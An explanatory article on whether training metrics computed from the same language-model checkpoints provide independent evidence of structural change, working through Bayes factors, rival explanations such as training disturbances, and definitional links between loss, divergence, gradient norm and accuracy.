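# The statistical independence of training metrics computed from the same network

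## What training metrics measure and what independence means

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, over many small steps. Researchers track this process with training metrics, which are numbers computed from the network at one point in training, such as its error on text it was not trained on. To compute them, researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. One complete training of a network is called a run, and computing a metric at each checkpoint of a run gives one curve. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026), for example, uses checkpoints of a language model from steps 100, 350, 1,250 and so on up to 30,800, spaced more closely early in training.

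Suppose that four such curves from one run jump at the same checkpoint, meaning that each changes much more over a short span of training than it does before or after. The loss drops, and the probe accuracy, the attention score and the output divergence rise sharply. If a researcher concludes that the network reorganised itself at that step, the number of separate confirmations depends on how independent the metrics are. A second metric that was bound to move once the first had moved adds no evidence.

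In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a network of 3.6 million weights on Shakespeare, one character at a time. At each checkpoint they had the network generate 30,000 characters of text, then measured how evenly real words were spread through it, how far the word counts departed from a random pattern, how long the real words were, and how many different words appeared. All of these measures shifted at around epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training text), while the loss stayed smooth. Hong and Hong took the agreement of "multiple independent, continuous metrics" as support for a genuine reorganisation. But all of these metrics come from the same sample of text and the same sorting of its words into correct and incorrect.

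### How each metric comes out of a checkpoint

In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) define a metric as a function that takes all the weights of a checkpoint and returns a single number. They used 14 such metrics, including the average size of the weights. Each of the four metrics in the opening example also needs an input besides the weights, and that input is different for each metric.

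For the loss, it is held-out text, meaning text that the network did not train on. The network assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the researcher looks up the probability of the word that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms:

$$L(t) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_t(w_i \mid \text{context of } w_i)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability according to the checkpoint at step $t$, and $N$ is the number of words. A word with probability 0.5 contributes 0.69, and one with probability 0.05 contributes 3.0. Some networks fill gaps instead of continuing a text. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied one of these, BERT, in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. They hid 15% of the words or word pieces and scored the network on its guesses.

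Computing probe accuracy requires labelled sentences. As a network processes a sentence, it produces activations, which are long lists of intermediate numbers for each word. The researcher freezes the checkpoint, collects the activations for labelled words (noun or verb, say), and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict each word's label from its activations. Probe accuracy is the share of labels the probe gets right on new sentences. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to seven labelling tasks, using a probe that blends the activations of all the network's layers and passes the blend through a single matrix. It scores the probe with macro-F1, a measure similar to accuracy that counts rare labels as heavily as common ones. A high score shows that the activations contain information about the labels, but not that the network uses it.

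The attention score also requires a grammatical analysis of the text. An attention head is a part of the network that, for each word, assigns the words of the text weights that sum to one. Chen and colleagues tested whether these weights follow grammar by using them to predict each word's grammatical parent. In "builds ugly nests", for example, the parent of "nests" is the verb "builds". A head's prediction for a word was the other word with the largest attention weight to or from it. For each kind of relation, such as subject or object, they kept the head with the most correct predictions. The score is the overall share of correct predictions on 1,000 newspaper documents.

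Output divergence measures how much the output probabilities of two checkpoints differ when they are given the same text. A common measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the probability of "cat" goes from 0.8 to 0.5 and that of "dog" from 0.2 to 0.5, the distance is 0.3. Chen and colleagues used it to compare separately trained networks, and the same formula works for successive checkpoints of one run. The distance tends to be larger when the checkpoints are further apart in training, so it also depends on how often checkpoints are saved.

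### Structural change and steady progress

A structural change is a reorganisation of how the network computes its outputs. In steady progress, the network gets more accurate without changing how it computes them. The clearest examples come from small networks that learn modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. Such a network first memorises the answers to its training problems, and storing those answers more firmly is steady progress. Much later it switches to computing answers using trigonometric identities, a structural change that gives it a general method that also works on problems it has never seen.

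None of the four metrics measures structural change directly. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* interprets a detected change point in a curve as the training step at which the model goes through a qualitative transition in telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, but this transition is inferred from the curve. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give two reasons to be cautious about such inferences in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks. In modular addition, the general method forms gradually over a long period while accuracy on new problems stays flat, and the accuracy jumps only afterwards. In controlled experiments, gradual improvements in many attention heads added up to a sharp jump in overall performance. Barez and colleagues call it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect genuine changes inside the network.

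Even the location of a jump takes some interpretation. Chen and colleagues define the break in a metric $f$ as the step $t$ that maximises

$$[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)]-[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)]$$

This is the change over the next $\Delta$ steps minus the change over the previous $\Delta$ steps, so the formula finds the step where the curve bends upward most. It returns a step for any curve, even a smooth one, so the researcher still has to judge whether the bend is large enough to call a jump.

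### What has to vary

Two events A and B are independent if

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B)$$

Two events are independent if learning that one happened doesn't change the probability of the other. Two metrics are independent if this holds for every pair of statements about their values, one about each metric. This definition requires probabilities, but a single finished run gives only fixed values, such as a loss of 3.1 and a probe accuracy of 82% at step 20,000. Asking whether the two metrics are independent therefore requires specifying what could have come out differently.

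Several things can vary between runs. One is the seed, the number that fixes a run's random initial weights and the order in which it sees the data. A researcher can train the same network again with new seeds and compare the metrics at the same step. Van der Wal and colleagues did this with ten seeds at each of five network sizes and 154 checkpoints per run. A researcher can also vary only the data order. Barez and colleagues describe forked runs, in which several continuations start from one checkpoint and differ in a single factor.

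Metrics also vary with the choice of evaluation examples. Even with the weights fixed, a different set of test sentences will give a slightly different loss and probe accuracy. These sampling errors are independent if the researcher draws separate sentences for each metric, but if both metrics use the same sentences, an unusually easy batch can improve both at once. Similarly, a text sample in Hong and Hong that happens to contain many real words can shift several of their statistics together.

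Finally, the checkpoint can vary within one run. In that case, almost any two metrics that improve with training are dependent, because later checkpoints are better on both.

The answer can change with the source. Here are invented values from four seeds at two checkpoints:

| Seed | Loss, step 10,000 | Probe accuracy, step 10,000 | Loss, step 30,000 | Probe accuracy, step 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
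| 1 | 5.0 | 50% | 3.0 | 80% |
| 2 | 5.0 | 52% | 3.0 | 82% |
| 3 | 5.2 | 50% | 3.2 | 80% |
| 4 | 5.2 | 52% | 3.2 | 82% |

If we fix the step at 10,000 and pick a seed at random, the probe accuracy is equally likely to be 50% or 52% whether the loss is 5.0 or 5.2. The two metrics are therefore exactly independent across seeds at that step, and also at step 30,000. But if we fix the seed and pick a checkpoint at random, the loss determines the probe accuracy.

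In the BERT runs of Chen and colleagues, the attention score spiked during a steep drop in the loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, and accuracy on a grammar test improved soon after. The three metrics move together within a run. But across 25 finished BERT networks with different seeds, Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between the attention score and either the loss or the grammar accuracy. With only 25 networks, they could easily have missed a weak correlation, so this doesn't show independence. It does show that metrics can be tightly linked within runs with little or no visible link between runs.

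Other metrics are related across runs. Van der Wal and colleagues flagged two of their fifty runs as outliers in final accuracy. Both were at the largest model size, and they were the only runs with sudden spikes in the loss. So loss and accuracy were related across seeds in that collection, at least where training went wrong.

A quantity that is the same for every seed is trivially independent of every other metric over seeds, because learning its value gives no new information. Van der Wal and colleagues used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints of each run into a few stages. For their networks with 160 million weights, the first change of stage came at step 2,000 for every seed. The timing of that change is therefore independent of any other metric over seeds, but this does not help someone counting confirmations. Van der Wal and colleagues warn that early changes of stage may be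 too consistent across seeds to reveal how they relate to the formation of particular mechanisms. How much the seed matters also depends on the task and the training set-up. Hu and colleagues trained 40 seeds of an image classifier and all 40 passed through the same stages in the same order, whereas on modular addition some runs learned the general method thousands of epochs before others.

### Same weights, independent numbers

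The four metrics are not necessarily statistically dependent just because they come from the same weights.

Take a list of $d$ numbers $w = (w_1, \dots, w_d)$ and draw each one independently from the same Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), centred on zero with spread $\sigma$. Treat the list as an arrow in $d$-dimensional space. The arrow has a length, $R = \sqrt{w_1^2 + \dots + w_d^2}$, and a direction, $Z = w/R$. If the draw is (3, 4), the length is 5 and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). Both calculations use every number on the list. The probability density of the whole list is

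$$\frac{1}{(2\pi\sigma^2)^{d/2}}\, e^{-R^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

The arrow's probability density depends only on its length, according to the University of Washington lecture notes *Curse of Dimensionality, Dimension Reduction*. Arrows of the same length are therefore equally likely, such as (3, 4), (5, 0) and (−4, 3), which all have length 5. Knowing the length gives no information about the direction, so the two are independent. Course notes from the University of Maryland prove this for every random arrow whose distribution stays the same under rotation.

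The independence of length and direction depends on the Gaussian distribution as well as on the two formulas. Suppose instead that there are two numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so that the tip of the arrow lands somewhere in a square. An arrow longer than 1 can't lie along an axis, because it would stick out of the square, so it points more towards a corner. At length 1.4, it has to point within a degree of a diagonal. Length and direction are now dependent, even though their formulas haven't changed.

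Engineers often draw a layer's initial weights from this kind of Gaussian, so the length and direction of that layer's weights are independent over seeds before training starts. Training may not preserve this independence, because each step changes the weights by an amount that depends on the data and on the weights themselves, and nothing in the procedure keeps the distribution symmetric.

In Hu and colleagues' image classifiers, the length grew from each stage to the next. In modular addition it fell, by 1.68 standard deviations in the runs that generalised fastest and by 0.59 and 2.08 in slower ones. They didn't test length against direction, so this evidence is indirect, but over those seeds the length had become informative about how soon the network would generalise. There is good reason to suspect that two metrics computed from the same weights are dependent, but we can't infer from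 this how strong the dependence is.

A researcher who sees four metrics jump at the same checkpoint can assess in stages how strongly they support a structural change. The first step is to specify how the metrics could have jumped together without one. This matters because the strength of the evidence depends on conditional independence, which means that once we know whether the change happened, knowing one metric gives no further information about another. The next steps are to identify metrics that are tied together by definition, and then outside causes such as a change of learning rate. The researcher can then measure the remaining dependence and calculate what each metric adds. If calculation can't settle the question, the last resort is to intervene on training itself.

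## Stating the rival explanation and the dependence that matters

Metrics that respond to the same structural change will correlate with each other for that reason. Computing correlations is therefore the wrong way to check four metrics that jumped together, because high values are expected if the change is real and are not a warning.

Take two metrics, say the probe accuracy and the attention score, and suppose that the structural change happens at a given step in half of all runs. Each metric jumps with probability 0.9 if the change happens and 0.1 if it doesn't. Suppose also that the metrics are conditionally independent. Within each group of runs, the probabilities then multiply:

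$$P(\text{both jump} \mid \text{change}) = 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$$

$$P(\text{both jump} \mid \text{no change}) = 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$$

Over all runs, both metrics jump with probability 0.41, the average of 0.81 and 0.01. Each metric jumps in half of all runs, so two independent metrics would both jump with probability 0.25. Dividing the difference, 0.16, by 0.25, the variance of a yes-or-no variable with even chances, gives a correlation of 0.64.

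All of this correlation comes from the change. Each metric has a correlation of 0.8 with the change, and Schlosshauer and Wheeler note that the correlation between two conditionally independent pieces of evidence is the product of their correlations with the hypothesis, here 0.8 × 0.8. That product is zero only if at least one metric is uncorrelated with the change. Such a metric would be no evidence for the change, so a researcher who kept only metrics that were uncorrelated with each other would discard useful ones.

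Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, repeat an example from the philosopher Branden Fitelson. A newspaper report and a radio report of the same baseball game are plausibly independent evidence about the game, but the reports are clearly correlated because both describe the same game.

A high correlation isn't reassuring either. In the example, both metrics jump in 41% of runs, neither in 41%, and exactly one in 18%. Suppose a second pair of metrics has these same percentages both in runs with the change and in runs without it, because something unrelated to the change often moves both. Their correlation is also 0.64, but a joint jump is no evidence of the change, because it is equally likely without it. Someone who knew only how often the metrics jump together could not tell the two pairs apart.

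The first pair fits a principle that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced in 1956. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), if two events are positively correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause that makes them conditionally independent. But *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle*, a supplement in the same encyclopedia, points out that not every common cause does this. Suppose that structural changes can be large or small, and that large ones move every metric while small ones move few. Then even if we know that a change happened, a jump in one metric makes it more likely that the change was large, and so that the next metric will jump too. A researcher who believes that the change caused all four jumps still has to argue separately for conditional independence.

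### When four jumps count for less than one

The Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence if the structural change happened, divided by its probability under the rival explanation. Multiplying the earlier odds on the change by this factor gives the new odds. One jump has a Bayes factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and four conditionally independent jumps have

$$\frac{0.9^4}{0.1^4} = 9^4 = 6561$$

A researcher who started with odds of 1 to 1,000 in favour of the change would end up with odds of about 6.6 to 1.

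The rival explanation is that four metrics jumped at the same step for four unrelated reasons, and it is very easy to find a better one. In *Common Cause Explanation*, Sober discusses the view, held in a tradition from Bertrand Russell to Wesley Salmon, that we should explain matching events by a common cause rather than by coincidence. But a structural change is only one possible common cause.

Suppose the rival has a common cause of its own. With probability 0.08, a disturbance such as a change of learning rate makes all four metrics jump. To keep the comparison fair, each metric's overall probability of jumping without a structural change stays at 0.1. The disturbance already accounts for 0.08 of this, so in the remaining 92% of cases each metric jumps with probability 0.02/0.92, or about 0.022. The probability that all four jump is then

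$$0.08 + 0.92 \times 0.022^4 \approx 0.08$$

and the Bayes factor is 0.656/0.08 = 8.2. Any one of the metrics would still give a factor of 9 by itself, so the four jumps together are now weaker evidence than one of them alone.

Adding the jumps one at a time shows how this happens:

| Jumps seen so far | Probability if the change happened | Probability under the rival | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
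| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.0804 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.0800 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.0800 | 8.2 |

If the rival explanation is true, the first jump already makes the disturbance 80% likely, so the second jump is only slightly less likely than it would be under the structural change. After two jumps, the disturbance is nearly certain under the rival, and it would move the other two metrics as well. Under the structural change, each metric still has a 10% chance of staying flat, so the third and fourth jumps are slightly more likely under the rival.

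The metrics could also depend on each other when the change does happen. In the extreme case they move as one, so that all four jump with probability 0.9 and otherwise none does. This gives four combinations:

| | Rival: four unrelated jumps | Rival: possible disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Change moves each metric separately | 6,561 | 8.2 |
| Change moves all four as one | 9,000 | 11.25 |

Dependence between the metrics under the change makes four jumps more likely and so raises the Bayes factor by about 37%, while dependence under the rival explanation cuts it by a factor of 800.

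If the rival includes the disturbance, a metric that fails to jump can be better evidence for the change than one that jumps. Suppose three of the metrics jump and the probe accuracy stays flat. If the change moves each metric separately, this result has probability 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.073. The disturbance can't produce it, because it moves all four metrics, so under the rival the three jumps must be unrelated. The Bayes factor is then about 7,900, but this depends on the assumption that the disturbance always moves all four metrics. If it instead moves each metric with probability 0.95, the factor is about 21, which is still twice the factor of 10 that four jumps would give in that case.

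### Agreement between metrics that share a weakness

A familiar idea holds that independent lines of evidence about a cause are better than dependent ones. Sober (1989), in *Independent Evidence about a Common Cause*, set out to identify what this idea presupposes. The second table shows that it does need presuppositions, since metrics that all move together under the change give 9,000, while metrics that move separately give 6,561.

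Bovens and Hartmann found a different exception in work that became part of their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In their model, an instrument is either reliable or unreliable. A reliable one gives a positive report exactly when the hypothesis is true. An unreliable one gives a positive report with a fixed probability $a$, whether or not the hypothesis is true. Suppose two instruments both give positive reports. Their reliability may be independent, or they may share it, so that either both are reliable or neither is.

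Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, works through a simplified version. If $r$ is the probability that a source is reliable, his formulas give these Bayes factors for two positive reports:

$$\text{independent: } \left(1+\frac{r}{a(1-r)}\right)^2 \qquad \text{shared: } 1+\frac{r}{a^2(1-r)}$$

With $r = 0.2$ and $a = 0.1$, independent sources give 12.25 and a shared source gives 26, so the less varied evidence is stronger. An unreliable shared source would give two positive reports only once in a hundred times, so two positive reports are good evidence that the source is reliable. In this model, sharing a source strengthens the evidence whenever $(1-a)(1-r)$ is above 0.5.

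Claveau objects that unreliable sources in science rarely behave like coin tosses. If he runs the same correlation command twice on the same data, he gets the same number twice, however irrelevant the data are to his hypothesis. He therefore models an unreliable source as having a fixed bias towards a positive or a negative report. Sources that share their reliability also share this bias, so the second report adds nothing. In the numerical example, the shared sources give 3.5, the same as a single report, while the independent ones still give 12.25.

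Which model fits the four curves better depends on what the metrics share. A disturbance that improves all of them at once is like a fixed bias, so Claveau's model fits it better. A damaged checkpoint file is closer to the coin toss, because it would move the metrics in unrelated directions. If all four metrics suddenly improve, that is therefore decent evidence that the file is sound, but it doesn't explain why the network improved.

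Most real cases lie between fully shared and fully independent reliability. When Claveau allowed for partial sharing, more independence usually gave the hypothesis more support. The exceptions all had low initial trust in the sources, with $r$ below 0.18. In some of them, the second positive report made the hypothesis less likely than it had been after the first. This happens when the sources are probably unreliable and an unreliable source tends to report positive anyway. The third and fourth jumps in the disturbance example similarly lowered the odds.

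Osimani and Landes (2023), in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, point out that in both models an unreliable source delivers completely irrelevant information. They model reliability differently and conclude that how we think of unreliability affects what consistent results are worth. Training metrics are rarely either fully reliable or completely irrelevant. Even a noisy probe accuracy partly tracks what the activations contain, so it is better to give each metric its own probability of jumping under each explanation than to sort the metrics into reliable and unreliable ones.

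### Shared apparatus and the elimination of rivals

Scientists often call two lines of evidence independent when they rely on different materials, instruments or theories. Stegenga and Menon call this ontic independence and distinguish it from conditional independence. Metrics from one checkpoint lack ontic independence because they are all computed from the same weights.

Stegenga and Menon illustrate the danger with the 1944 experiments in which Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty identified the substance that transforms one type of bacterium into another. They had six kinds of evidence that it was DNA, including its chemical composition, ultraviolet absorption and molecular weight. They also found that an enzyme that breaks down DNA inactivated it, while enzymes that break down protein did not. But all six analyses relied on the same method of isolating and purifying the substance.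 Critics objected that the purified substance could contain up to 5% protein without the chemical tests detecting it, and that this protein might be the real cause of the transformation. The conclusion was right, but the six results were much less separate than they looked. The shared text sample in Hong and Hong creates a similar dependence.

Stegenga and Menon argue, however, that lines of evidence can safely share a well-established theory such as wave optics, and that only the doubtful assumptions have to be independent. Nobody doubts that an intact checkpoint contains the network's weights. So the four metrics can safely share those weights as long as only a structural change is likely to have moved the weights or the measurements in a way that makes all four jump.

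Conversely, ontic independence doesn't guarantee that two pieces of evidence support a hypothesis more strongly together than either does alone. Stegenga and Menon imagine a detective with a list of suspects, half of them from La Jolla. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond, compared with 40% of the others, and the same percentages have type A blood. A blond hair at the scene therefore favors a La Jolla suspect by a Bayes factor of 1.5, and so does a drop of type A blood. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others. Together, the two clues have a Bayes factor of 0.5, which favors a suspect from elsewhere, even though the blood test and the hair analysis have nothing in common.

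Conditional independence rules such cases out. Stegenga and Menon prove that if two pieces of evidence each support a hypothesis, and are independent of each other both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false, then together they support it more than either does alone. They also admit that experimenters often can't tell whether these conditions hold.

Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, doubts that scientists look for independence when they vary their methods. His main example is the botanist Robert Brown, who in 1827 saw pollen grains moving in water. Brown first ruled out currents and evaporation. He then suspected that only one plant's pollen moved this way, but pollen from other plants did too. Finally, he found that powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, also moved, so the cause could not be a vital force in living matter.

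These experiments were far from independent. Pollen in water and mineral dust in water could both mislead for the same reasons, such as the water or how the particles were suspended. If one misled us, we would trust the other less. Yet physicists rightly counted them as different tests. On Schupbach's account, a new test adds the right kind of variety if it discriminates between the favoured explanation and a rival. In the earlier *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, he traces this approach to the philosopher Paul Horwich, who tied the value of varied evidence to how well it eliminates alternatives.

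Schupbach objects that even if the hypothesis is false, something else may explain all the evidence, and then one result makes the next more likely. For the four curves, that other explanation is the disturbance. Stegenga and Menon find the objection compelling, and they agree that conditional independence falls well short of justifying the special confidence many people place in agreeing results. They still defend conditional independence as a good account of one kind of independent evidence. Schupbach's account is more useful in practice, because a researcher who can't verify conditional independence can still choose the next metric by asking which rival explanation it would eliminate. A fifth metric that the disturbance would also move is of little use, even if its formula is very different.

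### Writing down the rivals

To calculate a Bayes factor, a researcher needs rival explanations specific enough to assign probabilities to the data. "The jumps are an artefact" is too vague, but "the evaluation text at step 20,000 happened to be unusually easy" is specific enough. It predicts a lower loss at that checkpoint and, if the researcher draws new text each time, a return to the old level at the next. It predicts no jump in probe accuracy if the probe uses separate sentences.

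For each rival, the researcher writes down how likely it is if there was no structural change, and how likely it then is that all four metrics jump. Before that, they should fix what counts as a jump and how close together the jumps have to be, because a looser definition makes coincidences more likely. The probability of the four jumps without a structural change is the weighted average over the rivals:

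$$P(\text{four jumps} \mid \text{no change}) = \sum_k P(\text{rival}_k \mid \text{no change})\,P(\text{four jumps} \mid \text{rival}_k)$$

Here is an invented list of three rivals that don't overlap:

| Rival | Probability if there was no change | Probability of four jumps | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four unrelated jumps | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Disturbance in training | 0.07 | 0.8 | 0.056 |
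| Unusual evaluation text | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.009 |

The products add up to 0.065, so if the four jumps have probability 0.656 under the change, the Bayes factor is about 10. The disturbance accounts for 86% of the total, even though its prior probability is low. If the researcher can rule it out, the other two rivals share the remaining probability and the factor rises to 67. Ruling out the unusual text as well brings it back to 6,561. The researcher would do better to spend an afternoon reading the training log than to add more metrics. If the log shows a disturbance, the structural change may still have happened too, but the jumps are weak evidence for it because they would probably have occurred anyway.

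Some of these probabilities can come from earlier runs. Others will be guesses, and it helps to try a range of values for those. In the example where the disturbance always moves all four metrics, the factor is 8.2 if the disturbance has probability 0.08, about 65 at 0.01, and about 600 at 0.001. Even 600 is less than a tenth of the original 6,561. If the conclusion holds at one end of a plausible range and fails at the other, the four curves aren't enough to settle the question.

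### When the list may be incomplete

Brown ruled out one rival explanation after another, but the right one came almost 80 years later, when Albert Einstein traced the motion to the molecules of the liquid. A researcher with four curves can also overlook a cause. As a precaution, the researcher can list the rival explanations before looking at the curves, and ask someone who doubts the structural change to add to the list. In the DNA case, critics pressed the possibility of protein contamination.

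Another is to reserve some probability for causes that nobody has listed. Call it $c$, and assume the worst, namely that an unlisted cause would make all four metrics jump for certain. The Bayes factor is then at least

$$\frac{P(\text{four jumps} \mid \text{change})}{(1-c)\,P(\text{four jumps} \mid \text{listed rivals}) + c}$$

Suppose the only listed rival is four unrelated jumps and $c$ is 0.01. The guaranteed factor is then 65 instead of 6,561, and adding metrics can't raise it much. If every metric jumps, the factor is 8.3 for one metric, 41 for two and 66 for three, then falls, reaching 35 for ten. Even if the metrics always jumped when the change happened, the factor could not exceed $1/c$, which is 100 here. To raise it further, the researcher has to justify a smaller $c$, for instance by looking for new causes and finding none.

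Extra metrics can still protect against errors in a single measurement, even when they add almost no protection against a disturbance that moves them all. Staley (2004), in *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims*, distinguishes the strength of evidence from the security of a claim about evidence, meaning how well the claim survives if some of its assumptions turn out to be false. If a researcher later finds a bug in the probe, the claim that something happened at that step still has support, provided the loss and the attention score also jumped and their code doesn't share the bug.

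Any value of $c$ is partly a guess. A researcher who can't defend one can report a separate Bayes factor for each named rival. With the invented numbers above, the four jumps favour the structural change over unrelated jumps by 6,561 to 1 and over unusual evaluation text by 2.2 to 1. The factor against the disturbance is 0.82, which slightly favours the disturbance. Adding a fourth rival would not change any of these three factors.

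## Finding metrics linked by their definitions

Some metrics have to move together because of how researchers calculate them, whatever the network has learned. Researchers can find most of these definitional links with simple algebra before looking at the curves. If they can calculate metric B from metric A, then once A has jumped, B jumps with probability 1 under the structural change and under every rival explanation. The Bayes factor for B is then 1, so B adds no evidence.

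Many links hold in only one direction. If a jump in A forces a jump in B, but B can also jump alone, then a jump in both is exactly as strong evidence as the jump in A. A researcher therefore has to know which metric's jump forces the other's.

### Loss and output divergence

The loss compares a checkpoint's probabilities with the data, and the output divergence compares the probabilities of two checkpoints. The link between them is easiest to see with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities $p$ is from another set $q$:

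$$\mathrm{KL}(p, q) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

It is zero if the two sets are equal and positive otherwise, and swapping $p$ and $q$ can change its value.

In a given context, let "data" stand for the true probabilities of the next word. A model's expected loss is the entropy of the data, which no model can remove, plus KL(data, model). The entropy is the same for both checkpoints, so it cancels when we subtract one loss from the other:

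$$L_{\text{old}} - L_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{KL}(\text{data}, \text{old}) - \mathrm{KL}(\text{data}, \text{new})$$

If the new checkpoint matches the data exactly, the last term is zero and the fall in loss equals KL(new, old). For example, suppose there are two possible words, the old probabilities are (0.5, 0.5), and the new probabilities and the data are both (0.9, 0.1). The loss then falls from 0.693 to 0.325 nats, and the difference, 0.368 nats, is also KL(new, old).

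If the new checkpoint is still far from the data, the change in loss and the change in outputs can differ greatly in size. Suppose one word is certain to come next and its predicted probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. The loss falls by 4.6 nats, but KL(new, old) is only 0.036 and the total variation distance is about 0.01. The only general rule is that the loss on a given text can't change unless the outputs change.

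Output divergence, however, can jump without a jump in the loss. If the data are (0.5, 0.5) and the model moves from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.7), its loss stays at 0.780 while the divergence is 0.339. A jump in divergence alone would therefore be evidence in its own right.

In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) looked for sudden changes with divergences, partly because performance measures such as the loss can stay the same when a network's method changes. They showed that between neighbouring checkpoints, every smooth divergence is approximately a constant times the Fisher information times the square of the distance between the checkpoints. For small changes, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, is therefore about a quarter of KL, so the two curves have almost the same shape. Halving the distance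 between checkpoints also cuts the divergence to about a quarter, but the change in loss only to about half.

Arnold and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, using checkpoints 1,000 training steps apart (they call the steps epochs). With very short prompts such as "I" or "?", the divergence peaked near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. They compared the checkpoints on either side of each peak and confirmed that it came from a single odd checkpoint, after which the outputs returned almost to their earlier state. When they instead compared averages over six checkpoints on each side, the outliers mattered less, though a peak near 80,000 remained. Researchers should compare the checkpoints on either side of a jump in output divergence before treating it as a lasting change.

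### Loss and gradient norm

The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, and its norm is the length of that list treated as an arrow. Gradient flow is an idealised form of training in which the weights move continuously downhill, so that $dw/dt = -\nabla L$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \nabla L \cdot \frac{dw}{dt} = -\lVert \nabla L \rVert^2$$

Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared gradient norm. A jump in the gradient norm is therefore the same event as a sudden steepening of the loss curve. The gradient norm determines the slope of the loss curve but not its height.

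Real training takes separate steps, and large ones weaken the link. Suppose there is a single weight $w$ and a bowl-shaped loss $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. If the slope is $g$, a step with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the loss by

$$\eta g^2 \left(1 - \frac{\eta h}{2}\right)$$

With $\eta h = 0.1$, this is within 5% of the gradient-flow value. With $\eta h = 2$, the weight lands at the same height on the opposite side of the bowl, so the loss doesn't fall, however large the gradient.

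Training also estimates the gradient from a small random batch of text, and the noise in this estimate inflates its norm. If the true squared norm is 1 and the noise adds 10 on average, doubling the true value makes the loss fall twice as fast (for small steps), but the measured squared norm rises only from about 11 to 12.

Adam, a very common training algorithm for language models, changes the relation again. It divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's recent size, so when the gradients are steady, all the weights move by about the same amount. The fall in loss then depends on the sum of the gradients' absolute values. If every gradient doubles, the squared gradient norm quadruples, but the loss falls only twice as fast once the running averages have adjusted.

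Even under gradient flow, the gradient norm is linked only to the loss on the training text. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) reports that Arnold and Lörch (2025) studied sudden changes during fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model, and found that the model's behaviour changed substantially later than the gradient norm peaked.

### Average loss and the gap between late and early words

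A language model usually predicts late words in a text better than early ones because it has more context for them. Researchers measure this advantage by subtracting the loss on early words from the loss on late words, and often call the result an in-context learning score. They may then plot this score next to the average loss, which also includes the losses on those early and late words.

If the text has equal numbers of early and late words, the two metrics are

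$$\text{average} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{late} + \text{early}), \qquad \text{score} = \text{late} - \text{early}$$

Suppose the late and early losses are uncorrelated, with variances $v_{\text{late}}$ and $v_{\text{early}}$ across seeds (or whatever else the researcher lets vary). The covariance of the average and the score is $\tfrac{1}{2}(v_{\text{late}} - v_{\text{early}})$. The average has variance $\tfrac{1}{4}(v_{\text{late}} + v_{\text{early}})$ and the score has variance $v_{\text{late}} + v_{\text{early}}$, so their correlation is

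$$\frac{v_{\text{late}} - v_{\text{early}}}{v_{\text{late}} + v_{\text{early}}}$$

If the late loss has four times the variance of the early loss, the correlation is 0.6, even though the two underlying losses are unrelated. If the variances are equal, the correlation is zero.

In practice the late and early losses probably correlate, since a better network tends to predict all words better. This strengthens the correlation between the average and the score. With a variance ratio of 4, for example, a correlation of 0.8 between the two losses raises that correlation from 0.6 to 0.78.

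Even if the average and the score have zero correlation, a jump in both at once doesn't count as two pieces of evidence. Suppose the late loss suddenly falls by 0.4 nats and the early loss stays where it is. The average then falls by 0.2 and the score by 0.4, both because of the change in the late loss. Plotting the early and late losses separately is better, because the average and the score can both be calculated from them, and neither loss is defined in terms of the other.

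### Accuracy and loss from the same probabilities

A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next word and converts the logits into probabilities. The loss depends on the probability of the correct word. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct word has the highest probability.

A low enough average loss guarantees high accuracy. If the loss on a word is below ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, the correct word has a probability above 0.5, so no other word can rank above it. Every error therefore adds at least 0.69 nats to the total loss, and the error rate can't exceed the average loss divided by 0.69. An average loss of 0.069 guarantees an accuracy of at least 90%. At a loss of 2 or 3 nats, the bound is above 100%, so it doesn't limit the error rate.

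Accuracy can also jump when the loss hardly moves. On a question with two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51 changes accuracy from 0 to 1 but lowers the loss by only 0.04 nats. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the loss by 0.41 nats and leaves accuracy unchanged.

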